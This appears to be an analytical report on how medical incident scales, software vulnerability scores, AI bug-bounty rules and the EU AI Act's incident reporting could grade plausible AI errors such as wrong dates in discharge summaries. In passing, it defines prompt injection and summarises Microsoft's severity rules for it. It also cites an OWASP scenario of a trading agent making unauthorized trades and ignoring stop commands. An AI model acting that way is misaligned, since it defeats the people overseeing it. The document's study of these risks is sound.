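A wrong stopping date for a drug may not cause harm until the fourth month, after the person who noticed the mistake has filed a report. The NCC MERP index has no letter category for harm that is still unknown, a problem that two other systems handle in different ways.

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) publishes the Common Formats, standard definitions and questions that hospitals can adopt voluntarily. They divide events into three types, which AHRQ's *Dashboard Information* illustrates with drugs. If a nurse hands a patient the wrong medicine and the patient refuses to take it, the event is an incident because it reached the patient. If the nurse discovers the mistake before giving the medicine, it is a near miss. An out-of-date medicine on a shelf is an unsafe condition because no particular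 patient is involved yet. By the same logic, a patient who spots a false statement in an AI-written letter has experienced an incident, even if it is corrected immediately.

When AHRQ (2012) revised the hospital format, it cut its harm scale to severe, moderate, mild and none, and moved duration into a separate question, answered as permanent (a year or more), temporary or unknown. A reporter can now record moderate harm of unknown duration, which is not possible with NCC MERP's letter categories.

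The Oregon Patient Safety Commission's *What was the extent of harm to the patient?* defines the same levels. Severe harm interferes significantly with the patient's functional ability or quality of life, and moderate harm affects them less. An older version defines mild harm as minimal symptoms or loss of function, or an injury whose only consequence is more treatment, monitoring or time in hospital. The reporter has to predict how impaired the patient will be after treatment, so a frightening event with a good prognosis can get a low grade.

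In England, staff record events in the national Learn from Patient Safety Events service, which has separate scales for physical and psychological harm. NHS England's *Policy guidance on recording patient safety events and levels of harm* sets out the criteria, and the table gives the main ones.

| Level | Physical harm | Psychological harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | No physical harm | No specific harm that the person recording knows of |
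| Low | Extra observation or minor treatment, at most one further visit, and no effect on independence or on other treatment | Distress that needs at most one visit, or disturbs normal activities for no more than a few days |
| Moderate | More care than that, but under two weeks of extra hospital care or six months of treatment; or independence limited for under six months | Treatment for under six months, or a new mental health diagnosis with recovery expected within six months |
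| Severe | Permanent harm, immediate life-saving treatment, a shorter life expectancy, or care and lost independence beyond the moderate limits | Treatment or disruption for more than six months, or a new diagnosis without expected recovery in that time |
| Fatal | The patient has died and the incident may have contributed | No such level |

NHS England instructs staff to grade the actual effect on the patient and not to speculate about worse harm that could have followed. But the criteria include treatment that a patient is "likely to need", so staff still have to predict some outcomes. There is no "unknown" grade. If the final outcome is unknown, staff enter their best assessment and amend it when they learn more.

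The difference matters for errors that surface late. An analyst can count the AHRQ reports marked "unknown" and follow them up. A provisional "no harm" in the English system looks the same as a settled one, and it stays in the database unless somebody remembers to review it. If the corrected grade is moderate or higher on either scale, it triggers the Duty of Candour, the legal duty to be open with the patient about what happened.

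Staff also record a near miss as "no harm" if they can identify the patient, and they should describe in free text how someone protected the patient. An error that a pharmacist stopped therefore gets the same grade as one that the patient luckily survived, and only the text distinguishes them. From January to March 2026, 94.2% of 739,846 graded incidents involved low or no physical harm, according to Patient Safety Learning's *NHS England patient safety event data quarterly publication* (2026).

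Some incidents are graded "no harm" even though their reports describe harm. Hope, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing the hidden harms in end-of-life care*, read 388 "no harm" reports about injectable drugs and found that 107 described harm. In one, a nurse had given ten times the prescribed dose of an antipsychotic and the patient died within hours. Of the 107, 43 described psychological harm. The reports came from the previous national system, whose definitions did not explicitly include it. The new scale for psychological harm may help, but it is still experimental. According to Patient Safety Learning, NHS England leaves it out of the published figures because it has little confidence in the grading so far.

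NHS England instructs staff to record incorrect software outputs and problems with AI tools if these affect or could affect clinical decisions, and to include the software version if they know it.

The other instruction, for events that involve many people, lets staff enter separate details for up to ten patients. If there are more than ten, staff need to enter only the patient with the most serious harm and can describe the rest in free text. The 60 wrong dates could therefore become one record, graded by the harm to the patient who bled, with the other 59 described in free text. This is better than unconnected separate reports, but a search by harm grade would return one injured patient and no indication that the error was repeated.

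### Serious and severe

Drug regulators define an adverse event as any unwelcome medical occurrence in a patient who received a drug, whether or not the drug caused it. They classify it as a serious adverse event if the patient dies, is in immediate danger of dying, has to enter hospital or stay there longer, is left with a lasting or significant disability, or has a child with a birth defect. They also include important medical events that need treatment to prevent one of these outcomes.

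"Severe" describes an event's intensity, which does not determine whether it is serious. A severe headache that passes by the evening is not serious, but a mild heart attack is, because it puts the patient in hospital. An event counts as life-threatening only if the patient was at risk of death when it happened, not if a worse form of it might have been fatal. Regulators use seriousness to decide which events need rapid reporting, which is practical because a hospital admission or a death is easier to establish than the intensity of a symptom.

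Some adverse events result from clinical care without anyone making a mistake, according to the Patient Safety Authority (2026), which collects reports from hospitals in Pennsylvania. Conversely, none of the 45 errors the pharmacist corrected led to an adverse event. The Kenyan trial had no serious adverse events, but patients could still have been harmed in ways that did not put them in hospital.

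Pennsylvania law defines a "serious event" as one that results in death, or in an unanticipated injury that requires additional health care. An "incident" could have injured the patient but did not cause an unanticipated injury or require additional care. The OECD, by contrast, uses "incident" for events that cause harm. Read literally, neither Pennsylvania definition covers a patient who needs extra blood tests but has no injury. Because hospitals and officials had trouble with borderline cases, 28 guiding principles took effect in 2015 to make reporting more consistent.

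Pennsylvania requires hospitals to report both incidents and serious events. Kepner and Jones (2026) report in *Patient Safety in Acute and Ambulatory Care in 2025* that 96.0% of that year's 326,672 reports were incidents and 4.0% were serious events. If Pennsylvania had collected only serious events, it would have had about 13,000 reports to learn from.

### Wrong and late diagnoses

A mistaken diagnosis is more like a plausible AI error than a wrong pill is. It reads like a correct one, other people act on it, and months may pass before anyone discovers the mistake. AHRQ released a separate format for such cases in 2022. It covers any missed opportunity to reach an accurate and timely diagnosis from "the information that existed at the time", and any failure to tell the patient the diagnosis, whether or not the patient was harmed.

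AHRQ's *Users' Guide and Glossary* (2022) describes an invented case. A 42-year-old woman goes to an emergency department after a minor car accident and has a CT scan of her chest. The radiology resident reports nothing abnormal, and she goes home. The final report identifies a nodule of about 1.2 cm in her right lung and recommends another scan in three months, but it is unclear whether anyone treating her ever reads it. A month later she shows her family doctor the summary from her emergency visit, which describes the scan as normal. The doctor's records system does not connect easily with the hospital's. Late that year she has a cough and is losing weight, and a chest X-ray shows a mass, which turns out to be lung cancer. A radiologist compares the X-ray with the old scan and finds the forgotten report.

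The summary in this case matched the first reading of the scan and became wrong when the final reading came in. If software had written it, it would be a typical plausible error, since the family doctor had no reason to doubt it. AHRQ still counts her follow-up appointment, as well as the emergency visit, as a missed opportunity because the correct information existed, even though she could not easily get it. The same test works for an AI summary that gives a wrong stopping date when the right one was in the chart, whether or not the reader could be expected to open the chart.

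The emphasis on what existed at the time is meant to counter two biases. Hindsight bias makes an outcome look more foreseeable than it was. Outcome bias makes people more likely to find fault with a decision when the patient fared badly. In AHRQ's other invented case, a man with back pain turns out to have an abscess near his spine. It is unclear whether his first appointment was a missed opportunity, because nobody examined his legs or knows what an examination would have found. Reviewers can still include it, because the format lets them mark a missed opportunity as definite, fairly certain or uncertain.

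AHRQ (2022) also lists the possible effects on the patient, from none to death, and includes two answers for doubtful cases: "unknown/unsure" and "probable impact, severity unquantifiable". The second is for a patient whose condition probably worsened because of the event, although nobody can observe or measure by how much. It would probably apply when doctors find a cancer nine or ten months late, because no one can compare the patient's condition with what it would have been after an earlier operation. It would also suit many plausible errors, because reviewers could record that the error probably mattered without inventing a level of harm.

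The format also includes the time from the first visit to the correct diagnosis and how the error was discovered. Someone may have taken a fresh look at the case, the patient may have pointed something out, or an autopsy or lawsuit may have revealed the error. The format has separate answers for data that staff found by chance and data they found through deliberate monitoring. If an organization recorded this about its AI errors, it could see how many its own checks had found.

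### How radiologists grade a miss

Radiology has a routine for finding errors that nobody has complained about. When radiologists read a new scan, they often have an older one of the same patient for comparison. In RADPEER, a peer-review program of the American College of Radiology, they also score the colleague's reading of the older scan:

- **1:** the reviewer agrees with the earlier reading.
- **2:** the reviewer disagrees, but the miss was understandable, because radiologists would not ordinarily be expected to make the correct finding.
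- **3:** the reviewer disagrees, and radiologists should make the correct finding most of the time.

For scores of 2 and 3, the reviewer adds an "a" if the discrepancy is unlikely to matter clinically and a "b" if it is likely to. A 3a is a poor reading that is unlikely to have affected the patient, while a 2b is an excusable miss that probably did. Until 2016, the college also had a fourth score for findings that radiologists should make almost every time.

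A single harm grade would combine these two separate judgments. The number shows how far the reading fell below what colleagues would expect, and the letter shows whether anyone needs to act for the patient's sake. A department can learn from its 3a scores even though none of those patients came to harm.

RADPEER covers only the reading of the scan. In AHRQ's lung cancer case, the radiologist who compared the images would presumably have given the final CT report a 1, since it described the nodule correctly. The failure was in getting the report to the people who needed it. The method also misses patients who never return for another scan. And a reviewer who has just seen a large tumor on the new image may be too quick to see its beginnings on the old one.

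### Looking back from later admissions

Researchers can also work backwards from the outcome. They take patients admitted with a dangerous disease, such as a stroke, and check their earlier records for visits about a possible early symptom, such as dizziness. Some of these visits will be unrelated to the stroke. But if dizziness visits that ended with a harmless diagnosis become much more common in the last days before the stroke, doctors probably missed some early strokes.

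In an invented example, a region admits 2,000 stroke patients in a year. In an ordinary week, four of them visit an emergency department with dizziness and go home with a harmless diagnosis. In the week before their strokes, 34 do. The excess of about 30 visits, equal to 1.5% of the admissions, probably represents missed diagnoses. The calculation cannot show which 30 of the 34 visits these were, so it can estimate missed diagnoses across the region but cannot show whether a particular doctor made an error.

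Researchers can also search forwards, starting with everyone sent home with a harmless diagnosis for dizziness and looking for strokes that followed. They then know the exposure, meaning the number of patients doctors could have misdiagnosed, which a backward search doesn't provide. Hospitals use a simpler version called a trigger. A program flags records with a suspicious sequence, such as a clinic visit followed within two weeks by an unplanned admission, and a clinician reads the flagged charts.

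AHRQ also has a format for reviewing old records, which it describes as complementary to event reports because reviewers who examine a defined group of patients can calculate rates (AHRQ, 2024). These reviewers depend on what somebody wrote down, whereas an event report comes from someone with direct knowledge of the incident. A comment table from the National Quality Forum (2019), which organized an expert review of the format, shows that "no harm" in the format meant "no harm was documented".

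A hospital could look for wrong stopping dates in this way by taking everyone admitted with a bleed while on a blood thinner and checking the date in their last discharge summary against the original notes. This might find the one patient in the example who bled, which could prompt a check of the other summaries. On its own, the search would miss the other 59, who never came back with a bleed. Looking back works best when an error leads to a distinctive illness within a predictable time, as a missed stroke does. An AI assistant's errors can affect any drug, test or appointment, so there may be no single outcome to start from.

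### Applying these grades to AI text

Grading how far an error traveled carries over most easily. A hospital could record whether a clinician deleted a wrong statement from the draft, left it in the final document, acted on it, or had to treat the patient because of it. In the Kenyan clinics, 48 of the 115 harmful AI recommendations apparently went no further than the draft advice, so they are close to NCC MERP's category B. The 67 that entered the final documentation need more investigation before anyone can assign them a category, because an error in the record may not have reached the patient.

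When a patient consults a chatbot directly, a wrong answer reaches the patient as soon as they read it, so almost no errors fall into category B. The patient is also the only person who can catch the error, and is often the person least able to recognize it. Outside medicine, an organization would have to decide what takes the patient's place. For a wrong figure in a company report, it might be the manager who relies on the figure or the customer who loses money.

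RADPEER's "understandable miss" could be useful for grading a reader's failure to notice an AI's error. A wrong stopping date looks as plausible as the right one, so a doctor who overlooks it has made an understandable miss. Most readers should catch a summary that gives the patient the wrong sex. Many understandable misses would suggest that asking doctors to read more carefully will not help, and that the hospital needs to check summaries against the chart.

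The grade is harder to apply to a language model. Radiologists have colleagues with similar training who know what a radiologist should see on a scan. A language model may summarize a long chart correctly and then get a simple date wrong, so neither a doctor's performance nor the model's own record on harder tasks shows which of its errors to excuse.

The medical scales are also designed for one event affecting one patient. If staff grade the 60 summaries separately, the letters won't show that one assistant made the same mistake 60 times. Staff can't add the letters up either, because they are ranks, like MIT's levels. RADPEER comes closer to what a hospital needs, since a department can collect the scores for each radiologist and compare error rates. A hospital could do the same for an AI assistant, but it would have to start a new count whenever the developer changed the model.

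Finally, a reviewer of a human error usually knows who made it and can talk to that person. Even then, AHRQ advises caution, because a doctor who seems not to have known about a disease may have considered it, rejected it for reasons that looked sound at the time, and since forgotten doing so. When a model drafts a summary and a clinician approves it, the clinician can explain why the date looked right, but probably not why the model wrote it.

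## How software security scores severity

Medical scales mostly grade what happened to a patient, whereas software security usually scores a flaw, often before anybody has misused it. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could exploit, such as a login page that accepts a blank password. A security incident is something that happened, such as a thief using that page to copy patients' records. One vulnerability may lead to no incidents or to thousands, so its score describes possible harm and, in the OECD's terms, grades a hazard.

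Many organizations use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which produces a number from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US non-profit that supports security response teams, published the specification for version 4.0 in 2023.

### How CVSS produces a score

CVSS starts with eleven base metrics. Five measure how easy an attack is, three cover damage to the vulnerable system, and three cover the same kinds of damage to other systems. The analyst assumes a reasonable worst case and an attacker who already knows the system well.

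A hypothetical clinic's appointment website has a search box that passes whatever a visitor types straight to the database. Anyone who types database commands can read, change or delete every record. This type of flaw, called SQL injection, has been well known for decades.

| Base metric | What the analyst decides | The search box |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Whether the attacker can strike from anywhere on the internet or has to be nearer, or even touch the machine | Network |
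| Attack complexity | Whether the attacker has to get around built-in defenses | Low |
| Attack requirements | Whether success depends on conditions such as lucky timing | None |
| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None |
| User interaction | Whether another person has to do something, knowingly or not | None |
| Confidentiality | How much restricted information the attacker can see | High |
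| Integrity | How far the attacker can make information untrustworthy | High |
| Availability | How far the attacker can stop the system from working | High |
| Effects on other systems (three metrics) | The same three kinds of damage elsewhere | None |

About 15 million combinations of answers are possible, including the optional metrics. FIRST sorted them into 270 sets of similar severity, asked experts to compare the sets, and fitted the resulting order to the scale. A CVSS score is a position in an expert ranking, so a score of 8 doesn't mean a flaw is twice as bad as one that scores 4.

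To find the right set, the calculator checks six groups of answers:

1. The attacker can use the search box from anywhere, without a login or anyone's help, so the first group is at its top level.
2. No defenses or special conditions stand in the way, which is also the top level.
3. The damage to the website is at the top level.
4. The damage to other systems is at the lowest level, because there is none.
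5. Nobody has entered whether attacks are happening, so the calculator assumes that they are.
6. Nobody has entered how much the clinic depends on this data, so the calculator assumes that the answer is "high".

The official calculator gives this pattern 9.3, the score for the most severe combination in the set. Milder combinations get a small deduction, which is the average of the contributions from the different groups. For example, a group would contribute 0.3 if the next set down scored 0.8 points lower and the flaw were three of eight steps toward the bottom of its own set. The search box example has no deduction because five groups have their worst possible answers and the formula leaves out any group that is already at its lowest level.

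Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 to 10 critical. The search box scores 9.3, so it is rated critical.

The clinic can then adjust the score. The threat metric records whether attackers are using the flaw. The score falls to 8.9 if someone has published a demonstration but there are no known attacks, and to 8.1 if there is no public demonstration either. Environmental metrics describe the clinic's setting, such as a firewall that makes the attack harder or a database that matters little to its work.

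The environmental values include one for human safety, which an organization can use if an attack could predictably cause at least a major injury. If altered appointments could delay urgent treatment enough to cause such an injury, the clinic could set this value, and the score would rise to 10. The software's maker can also mark a flaw as relevant to safety, but this supplementary mark does not change the score.

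The same search box can therefore score anything from 8.1 to 10 without any change to its code. FIRST recommends a label that shows which metrics went into a score, because software makers and public databases usually publish only the base score. It also leaves the number of customers affected, the money lost and threats to life or property for each organization to consider separately. (CVSS does have a supplementary value called "diffuse", but it means that one attack gains control of few resources, which has nothing to do with diffuse harm.)

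The decimals in CVSS scores suggest more precision than an expert ranking can support, and analysts can disagree about the answers used to calculate them. CERT/CC, a center that coordinates vulnerability reports, offers a version of CVSS 4.0 that gives only the severity band.

### A decision instead of a number

A clinic can't tell from a CVSS score of 9.3 whether to take its website offline tonight or wait for the next update. Spring, Hatleback and colleagues proposed Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (2019), partly to avoid problems with CVSS. An analyst using SSVC follows a decision tree, answering a few questions in sequence to reach a decision. Different organizations can use different trees.

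CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published a decision tree with four outcomes for use by governments and critical infrastructure (CISA, 2022). "Track" means monitoring the flaw and fixing it on the usual update schedule. "Track*" keeps that schedule but calls for closer monitoring. "Attend" brings in supervisors and calls for a fix sooner than usual. "Act" also brings in the organization's leaders and calls for a fix as soon as possible.

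The analyst first establishes whether attackers are using the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and whether it would give them partial or total control. The analyst then assesses the stakes by asking how much essential work depends on the software and what a successful attack would do to the public. The stakes are automatically high if the software directly supports an essential function or if the harm would be irreversible, as when several deaths are likely.

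An attacker could automate the attack on the clinic's search box and gain total control. That answers two of the questions, but the decision still depends on the others.

| What is known about attacks | Low stakes | Medium stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks and no public demonstration | Track | Track | Attend |
| Public demonstration | Track | Track* | Attend |
| Attacks are happening | Attend | Act | Act |

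CVSS and SSVC can lead to different priorities. CIRCL's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant that let an outsider obtain information over a network. Its CVSS score was 9.3, or critical. CISA's SSVC answers for the same flaw were no known exploitation, no automation and total technical impact. In the 2022 tree, those answers lead to Track, or to Track* if the stakes are high, so an organization using the tree would keep to its usual update schedule either way.

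SSVC could be useful for plausible errors because it considers where the flawed software is used. The same model may put a wrong date in a quiz app and in a discharge summary, but only the error in the discharge summary can harm a patient. A hospital could replace SSVC's question about attackers with one about whether the error is already appearing in real documents.

Two features of CISA's tree would cause trouble, though. It has no "unknown" answer, so analysts choose the most reasonable assumption from past events. Past events are misleading for silent errors, because a hospital that has never checked its summaries has no recorded errors. The thresholds for public harm are also high. Financial harm reaches the middle level only if it would probably bankrupt several people, so the invented tax advice that cost 40,000 people $60 each would count as minimal.

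### Integrity without an attacker

FIRST defines integrity as "the trustworthiness and veracity of information". A discharge summary with the wrong stopping date for a blood thinner lacks veracity. But the specification's main case of lost integrity is an attacker who changes data without permission. In the hospital example there was no attacker, and the assistant that wrote the wrong date had permission to write the summary.

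The other base metrics have the same problem. For example, an analyst cannot sensibly record what privileges the attacker needs when there is no attacker. Answering "none" to each question would raise the score by treating an ordinary mistake as an extremely easy attack, but no score can be calculated if the analyst treats the questions as inapplicable.

A wrong AI output may also have no fixed flaw behind it. The clinic's search box passes on dangerous commands every time, and a programmer can find the faulty line and repair it. The hospital's assistant gets one date in 200 wrong, possibly for several reasons, and may get the same date right on a second attempt. CVSS accounts for attacks that succeed only after repeated attempts, but it has no metric for how often ordinary use goes wrong.

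If an attacker had caused the same wrong date by hiding an instruction in the patient's chart, an analyst could score the flaw that allowed it. The patient's risk of bleeding would be the same, so the difference in cause is a poor reason to grade one error and not the other.

The CVE Program, which assigns catalog numbers to publicly known vulnerabilities, makes a similar distinction. Its rules define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit, with a negative effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability. The Copilot flaw qualified because an outsider could use it to obtain information, but a false sentence that Copilot writes on its own normally would not.

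In *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security*, Intigriti, which runs programs that pay outsiders to report flaws, considers CVSS the right tool for many AI security findings but argues that AI safety needs an approach specific to each customer. That is reasonable for severity, since the harm from a wrong date depends on who reads it. But two customers might then grade the same error differently, and nobody could compare their grades.

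### Scores and categories made for AI

OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of security risks, is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Version 0.8, released in March 2026, covers AI agents, which are systems that plan and take actions through other software (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

AIVSS takes a CVSS 4.0 score as a minimum and adds to it according to what the agent can do. The assessor rates ten factors at 0, 0.5 or 1, including whether the agent acts without human approval, how powerful its tools are, whether it remembers earlier sessions and how much its behavior varies for the same input. OWASP's example is an SQL injection flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0. Its severity is high in a passive reporting tool but critical in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

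Some of the risks AIVSS describes need no attacker. An agent may misread a tool's output and act on the mistake. In one scenario, a trading agent misinterprets an instruction, starts making unauthorized high-risk trades and ignores commands to stop. AIVSS also argues that because agents' behavior varies, assessors must consider probability as well as whether someone can exploit a flaw.

Even so, the calculation begins with a CVSS score, so a factual error not caused by a technical vulnerability has no starting score. The ten factors could still help an organization judge its exposure. For example, a wrong stopping date matters more if an agent sends it straight to a pharmacy than if a doctor has to approve it first. OWASP warns users not to average AIVSS scores, for the same reason that nobody should average NCC MERP's letters. It also advises them to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equally urgent.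 The project is also working on a version of SSVC for agents.

OWASP's separate list of the top ten risks for applications that use language models covers false output directly. In the edition published in August 2026 (OWASP, 2026), misinformation rose from ninth place to seventh, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). The new edition defines misinformation as false output credible enough to influence a decision. This is close to a plausible error that has reached the second stage on the path to harm, where a reader accepts it.

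Misinformation also ranks high when OWASP orders the risks by how often incidents occur. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, comes first in the main list despite relatively few recorded incidents. Both orderings rank types of risk, so a hospital cannot use them to decide whether its assistant's wrong dates are more urgent than its wrong drug names.

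The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is the least restrictive of these schemes. Anyone can contribute to the catalog, and its categories cover ethics and performance as well as security. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the full set, which includes "accuracy" and "generative misinformation". A contributor could therefore report a recurrent wrong date without attributing it to an attacker.

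However, few people have used it. Krawczyk and colleagues counted 40 vulnerabilities on its website, all from 2022 and 2023, and 10 reports of concrete cases, two of them from 2025. Although the scheme accepts plausible errors, it has too few reports to show which errors are common.

### What developers pay outsiders to report

Many software companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The rules about which flaws are in scope act as a reporting threshold, because a researcher who wants to be paid has little reason to look for flaws outside it.

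Microsoft publishes a severity classification for vulnerabilities in its AI systems. A prompt injection is rated "critical" if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or act with that user's privileges, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click something first, it is rated one level lower, "important". The severity of an attack that reveals a model's training data depends on how confidential the data are.

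Microsoft treats content problems separately, deciding only whether to investigate them and assigning no severity levels. Its "information integrity" category covers false, misleading or incomplete content, but only if it was "created with the intent to deceive or manipulate public understanding". Neither the hospital's assistant nor the doctor who approved the summary had that intent, so the 60 wrong dates fall outside the category. Microsoft could still investigate them, because its list of categories is not exhaustive and it welcomes reports about safety and harm to society.

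The fairness category covers unequal treatment, biased outcomes or poorer service for particular groups, whether or not anyone intended them. If the assistant got dates wrong more often for patients with foreign names, a researcher could report that pattern under fairness. If the same number of errors were spread evenly across all patients, no category would clearly fit. Microsoft is therefore already prepared to consider accidental faults that appear only across many outputs, as long as they affect some groups more than others.

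Other companies have handled reports of factual errors outside their bounty programs. When OpenAI opened its bug bounty in April 2023, the rules excluded the content of model responses, including hallucinations, and directed such reports to a feedback form. Google launched a separate reward program for AI flaws in October 2025 but asked people to report content problems through each product's feedback function. Google reasoned that rewarding individual reports is poorly suited to these problems because fixing them takes long-term work on trends across many reports.

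*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) examined the policies of 264 companies. It found that 36% offered no channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and that policies generally accepted flaws that expose data but often excluded hallucinations. The study attributes part of the difficulty to the probabilistic behavior of AI systems, which makes their flaws harder to classify, report and fix.

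Companies have a practical reason for these exclusions. Anyone can get a false answer from a chatbot within minutes, so paying a bounty for each one would attract thousands of nearly identical claims. But a feedback button relies on users to report errors they happen to notice, while a bounty can pay people to look for errors that ordinary users accept.

### Reporting an error rate

In a statistical flaw report, the reporter makes a claim about how often a system fails instead of reporting each bad answer separately, which would overwhelm the company. The reporter describes a type of task, runs the system on a sample of such tasks, and counts the errors under a stated rule. The company then judges whether the error rate is real and whether it matters.

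A 2025 AVID report shows why a pattern of outputs can be convincing when a single output is not. It describes a model that rates text as positive or negative. The sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" is neutral, but the model's rating changed with the country named. A user who saw the rating for only one country might take it for an odd mistake, but comparing several countries revealed a bias.

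*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a public test of this approach in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. The 495 participants tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A panel representing the developer judged their reports and paid for those that showed the model's public documentation needed to change, for example to clarify what the model could do or the risks of using it.

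Documentation thus served the purpose that a security policy serves for ordinary software. A participant had to show only that the model behaved differently from what its users had reason to expect, not that an attacker could break in. The weakness of this test is that developers write the documentation. If a company says only that its assistant "may make mistakes", almost any error rate is consistent with that statement. OLMo's panel could respond to a report by making the documentation more specific, but a company selling a product may be less willing to.

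In the hospital example, suppose the supplier claims that the assistant gets at most one stopping date in 1,000 wrong. A tester checks 1,000 randomly chosen summaries against the charts and finds one wrong date. This doesn't settle whether the claim is true, because a sample of that size would contain at least one error about 63% of the time even if the true rate were exactly one in 1,000. Finding five errors would be strong evidence against the claim, because at that rate a sample would contain five or more only about four times in 1,000.

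Because the report also gives the exposure, the supplier can repeat the test after changing the model to see whether the error rate has fallen. Correcting the five documents or adding a rule that blocks those particular dates would not lower the error rate.

Such reports can mislead if the tester deliberately chose complicated charts, because the rate then applies only to complicated charts. Misleading results also become more likely by chance when many people test at once. If 50 testers each checked a different item in the summaries, and the true error rate for every item were one in 1,000, there would be about a one in six chance that at least one tester found five errors. A company that pays for striking results should therefore repeat the test on a fresh sample before accepting the claim.

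A useful report also needs to grade how severe the consequences could be if a reader believes the error. None of the schemes above provides a standard way to combine that grade with the rate.

Later work has concentrated on getting reports to the right people. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) calls for standard flaw reports, disclosure programs that cover more than security, and legal protection for outside testers. It also calls for a way to pass reports on to other developers, because different companies' models often share flaws. This would help with plausible errors if several hospitals bought assistants built on one model.

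Outside testers can put 1,000 questions to a public chatbot, but they cannot check 1,000 discharge summaries because the charts are confidential. The hospital or its supplier has to count errors like the wrong stopping dates.

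## What the law requires to be reported

Whether a hospital must report its 60 wrong stopping dates to a regulator depends on which law covers the assistant. The European Union's AI Act, two US state laws on the most powerful models, and US and EU medical device rules set different reporting thresholds.

### Serious incidents under the AI Act

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report any "serious incident" to a national authority. Providers are companies that develop such a system or sell it under their own name. The Act contains no general duty to report errors. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm. The list resembles the OECD's, but most of the Act's items require more serious harm.

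| Harm in Article 3(49) | Deadline after the provider or user organization becomes aware |
|---|---|
| (a) Death, or serious harm to a person's health | 10 days for a death, otherwise 15 days |
| (b) Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| (c) Infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |
| (d) Serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

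The deadline also falls to two days for a "widespread infringement", an unlawful act that harms the collective interests of people in several EU countries. These deadlines are all maximums. *Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a provider to report as soon as it establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and allows it to send an incomplete report first.

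The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, published in September 2025, treats a system as malfunctioning if it does not perform as intended or falls short of the performance stated in the provider's documentation. The Commission's examples include misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy, so a wrong stopping date would probably count. The malfunction must also lead to harm, which is a harder condition to meet.

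Like the CSET framework, the Commission uses a but-for test for causation, but it requires only that the harm would probably not have occurred without the malfunction. The cause can also be indirect, so an incident can still be reportable when a human decision comes between the output and the injury. In one of the Commission's examples, software misreads a medical image, which leads a doctor to make a wrong diagnosis that harms the patient.

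Suppose the hospital's assistant were a high-risk system and Article 73 applied to it in full. The patient who bled should have stopped the blood thinner after three months. If the bleed came in the fifth month, the patient was probably taking the drug only because of the wrong date. If it came in the second month, the error cannot have caused it, because the patient would have been taking the drug anyway.

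The European Commission's draft counts a condition that puts someone in hospital as serious harm to health, so a bleed in the fifth month would be reportable. The two patients who needed extra blood tests are borderline, because the draft includes unplanned medical treatment only if it prevents a life-threatening illness or an impairment of the body. The other 57 wrong dates did no harm and would not be reportable. After reporting the bleed, the provider would have to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. The investigation might reveal the other wrong dates, but Article 73 does not require anyone to report them.

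The draft also excludes harm that results from unexpected errors by users. A supplier could argue that the doctor who approved the summary should have checked the date. This argument seems weak for plausible errors, since a supplier can easily foresee that a busy reader will accept a date that looks right.

The other three kinds of harm are harder to apply to plausible errors. For fundamental rights, the European Commission's draft would require reports only of infringements that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale". A false claim of drug use in one woman's medical letter may breach EU data protection law, which requires personal data to be accurate, but it affects only one person. An AI scribe that put false entries into thousands of records might qualify, so this is probably the part of the Act most likely to cover harm spread across many people. The draft is not entirely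 consistent, because its examples of indirect harm include one person who is refused a loan after a scoring error.

The Commission reads serious harm to property as mainly damage that makes a thing unusable for its purpose. The 40,000 people who each lost $60 to wrong tax advice have no damaged property, although the Commission tells providers in a footnote to consider the scale and monetary value of harm. In the draft, the Commission also treats the loss of patient data that cannot be reliably restored as a possible sign of irreversible disruption to infrastructure, but the hospital could restore the correct dates from its charts.

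The Commission applies the two-day deadline for a "widespread infringement" only to infringements that are already serious incidents, so small harms do not become reportable just by being widespread. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* argues that the draft concentrates on single occurrences with a simple cause and overlooks effects that build up. The article is mainly about several AI systems interacting, but one assistant that repeats the same error raises the same problem.

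The reporting period begins only when the provider or the organization using the system becomes aware of the incident, so a provider that discovers an error late can still meet the deadline. If an error gives no obvious sign, the period may never begin. Article 72 partly addresses this by requiring providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyze data on how their systems perform after sale. How many of these errors providers find will depend on whether they check outputs against the facts or mostly collect complaints.

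### Draft guidance and postponed rules

The guidance does not appear to be final. Article 73 required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the draft came out almost two months late. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) offers only draft documents, which were open for comment until 7 November 2025. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026 (*European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*), but none seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The draft is useful evidence of how the Commission reads the Act, but a court could read the Act differently.

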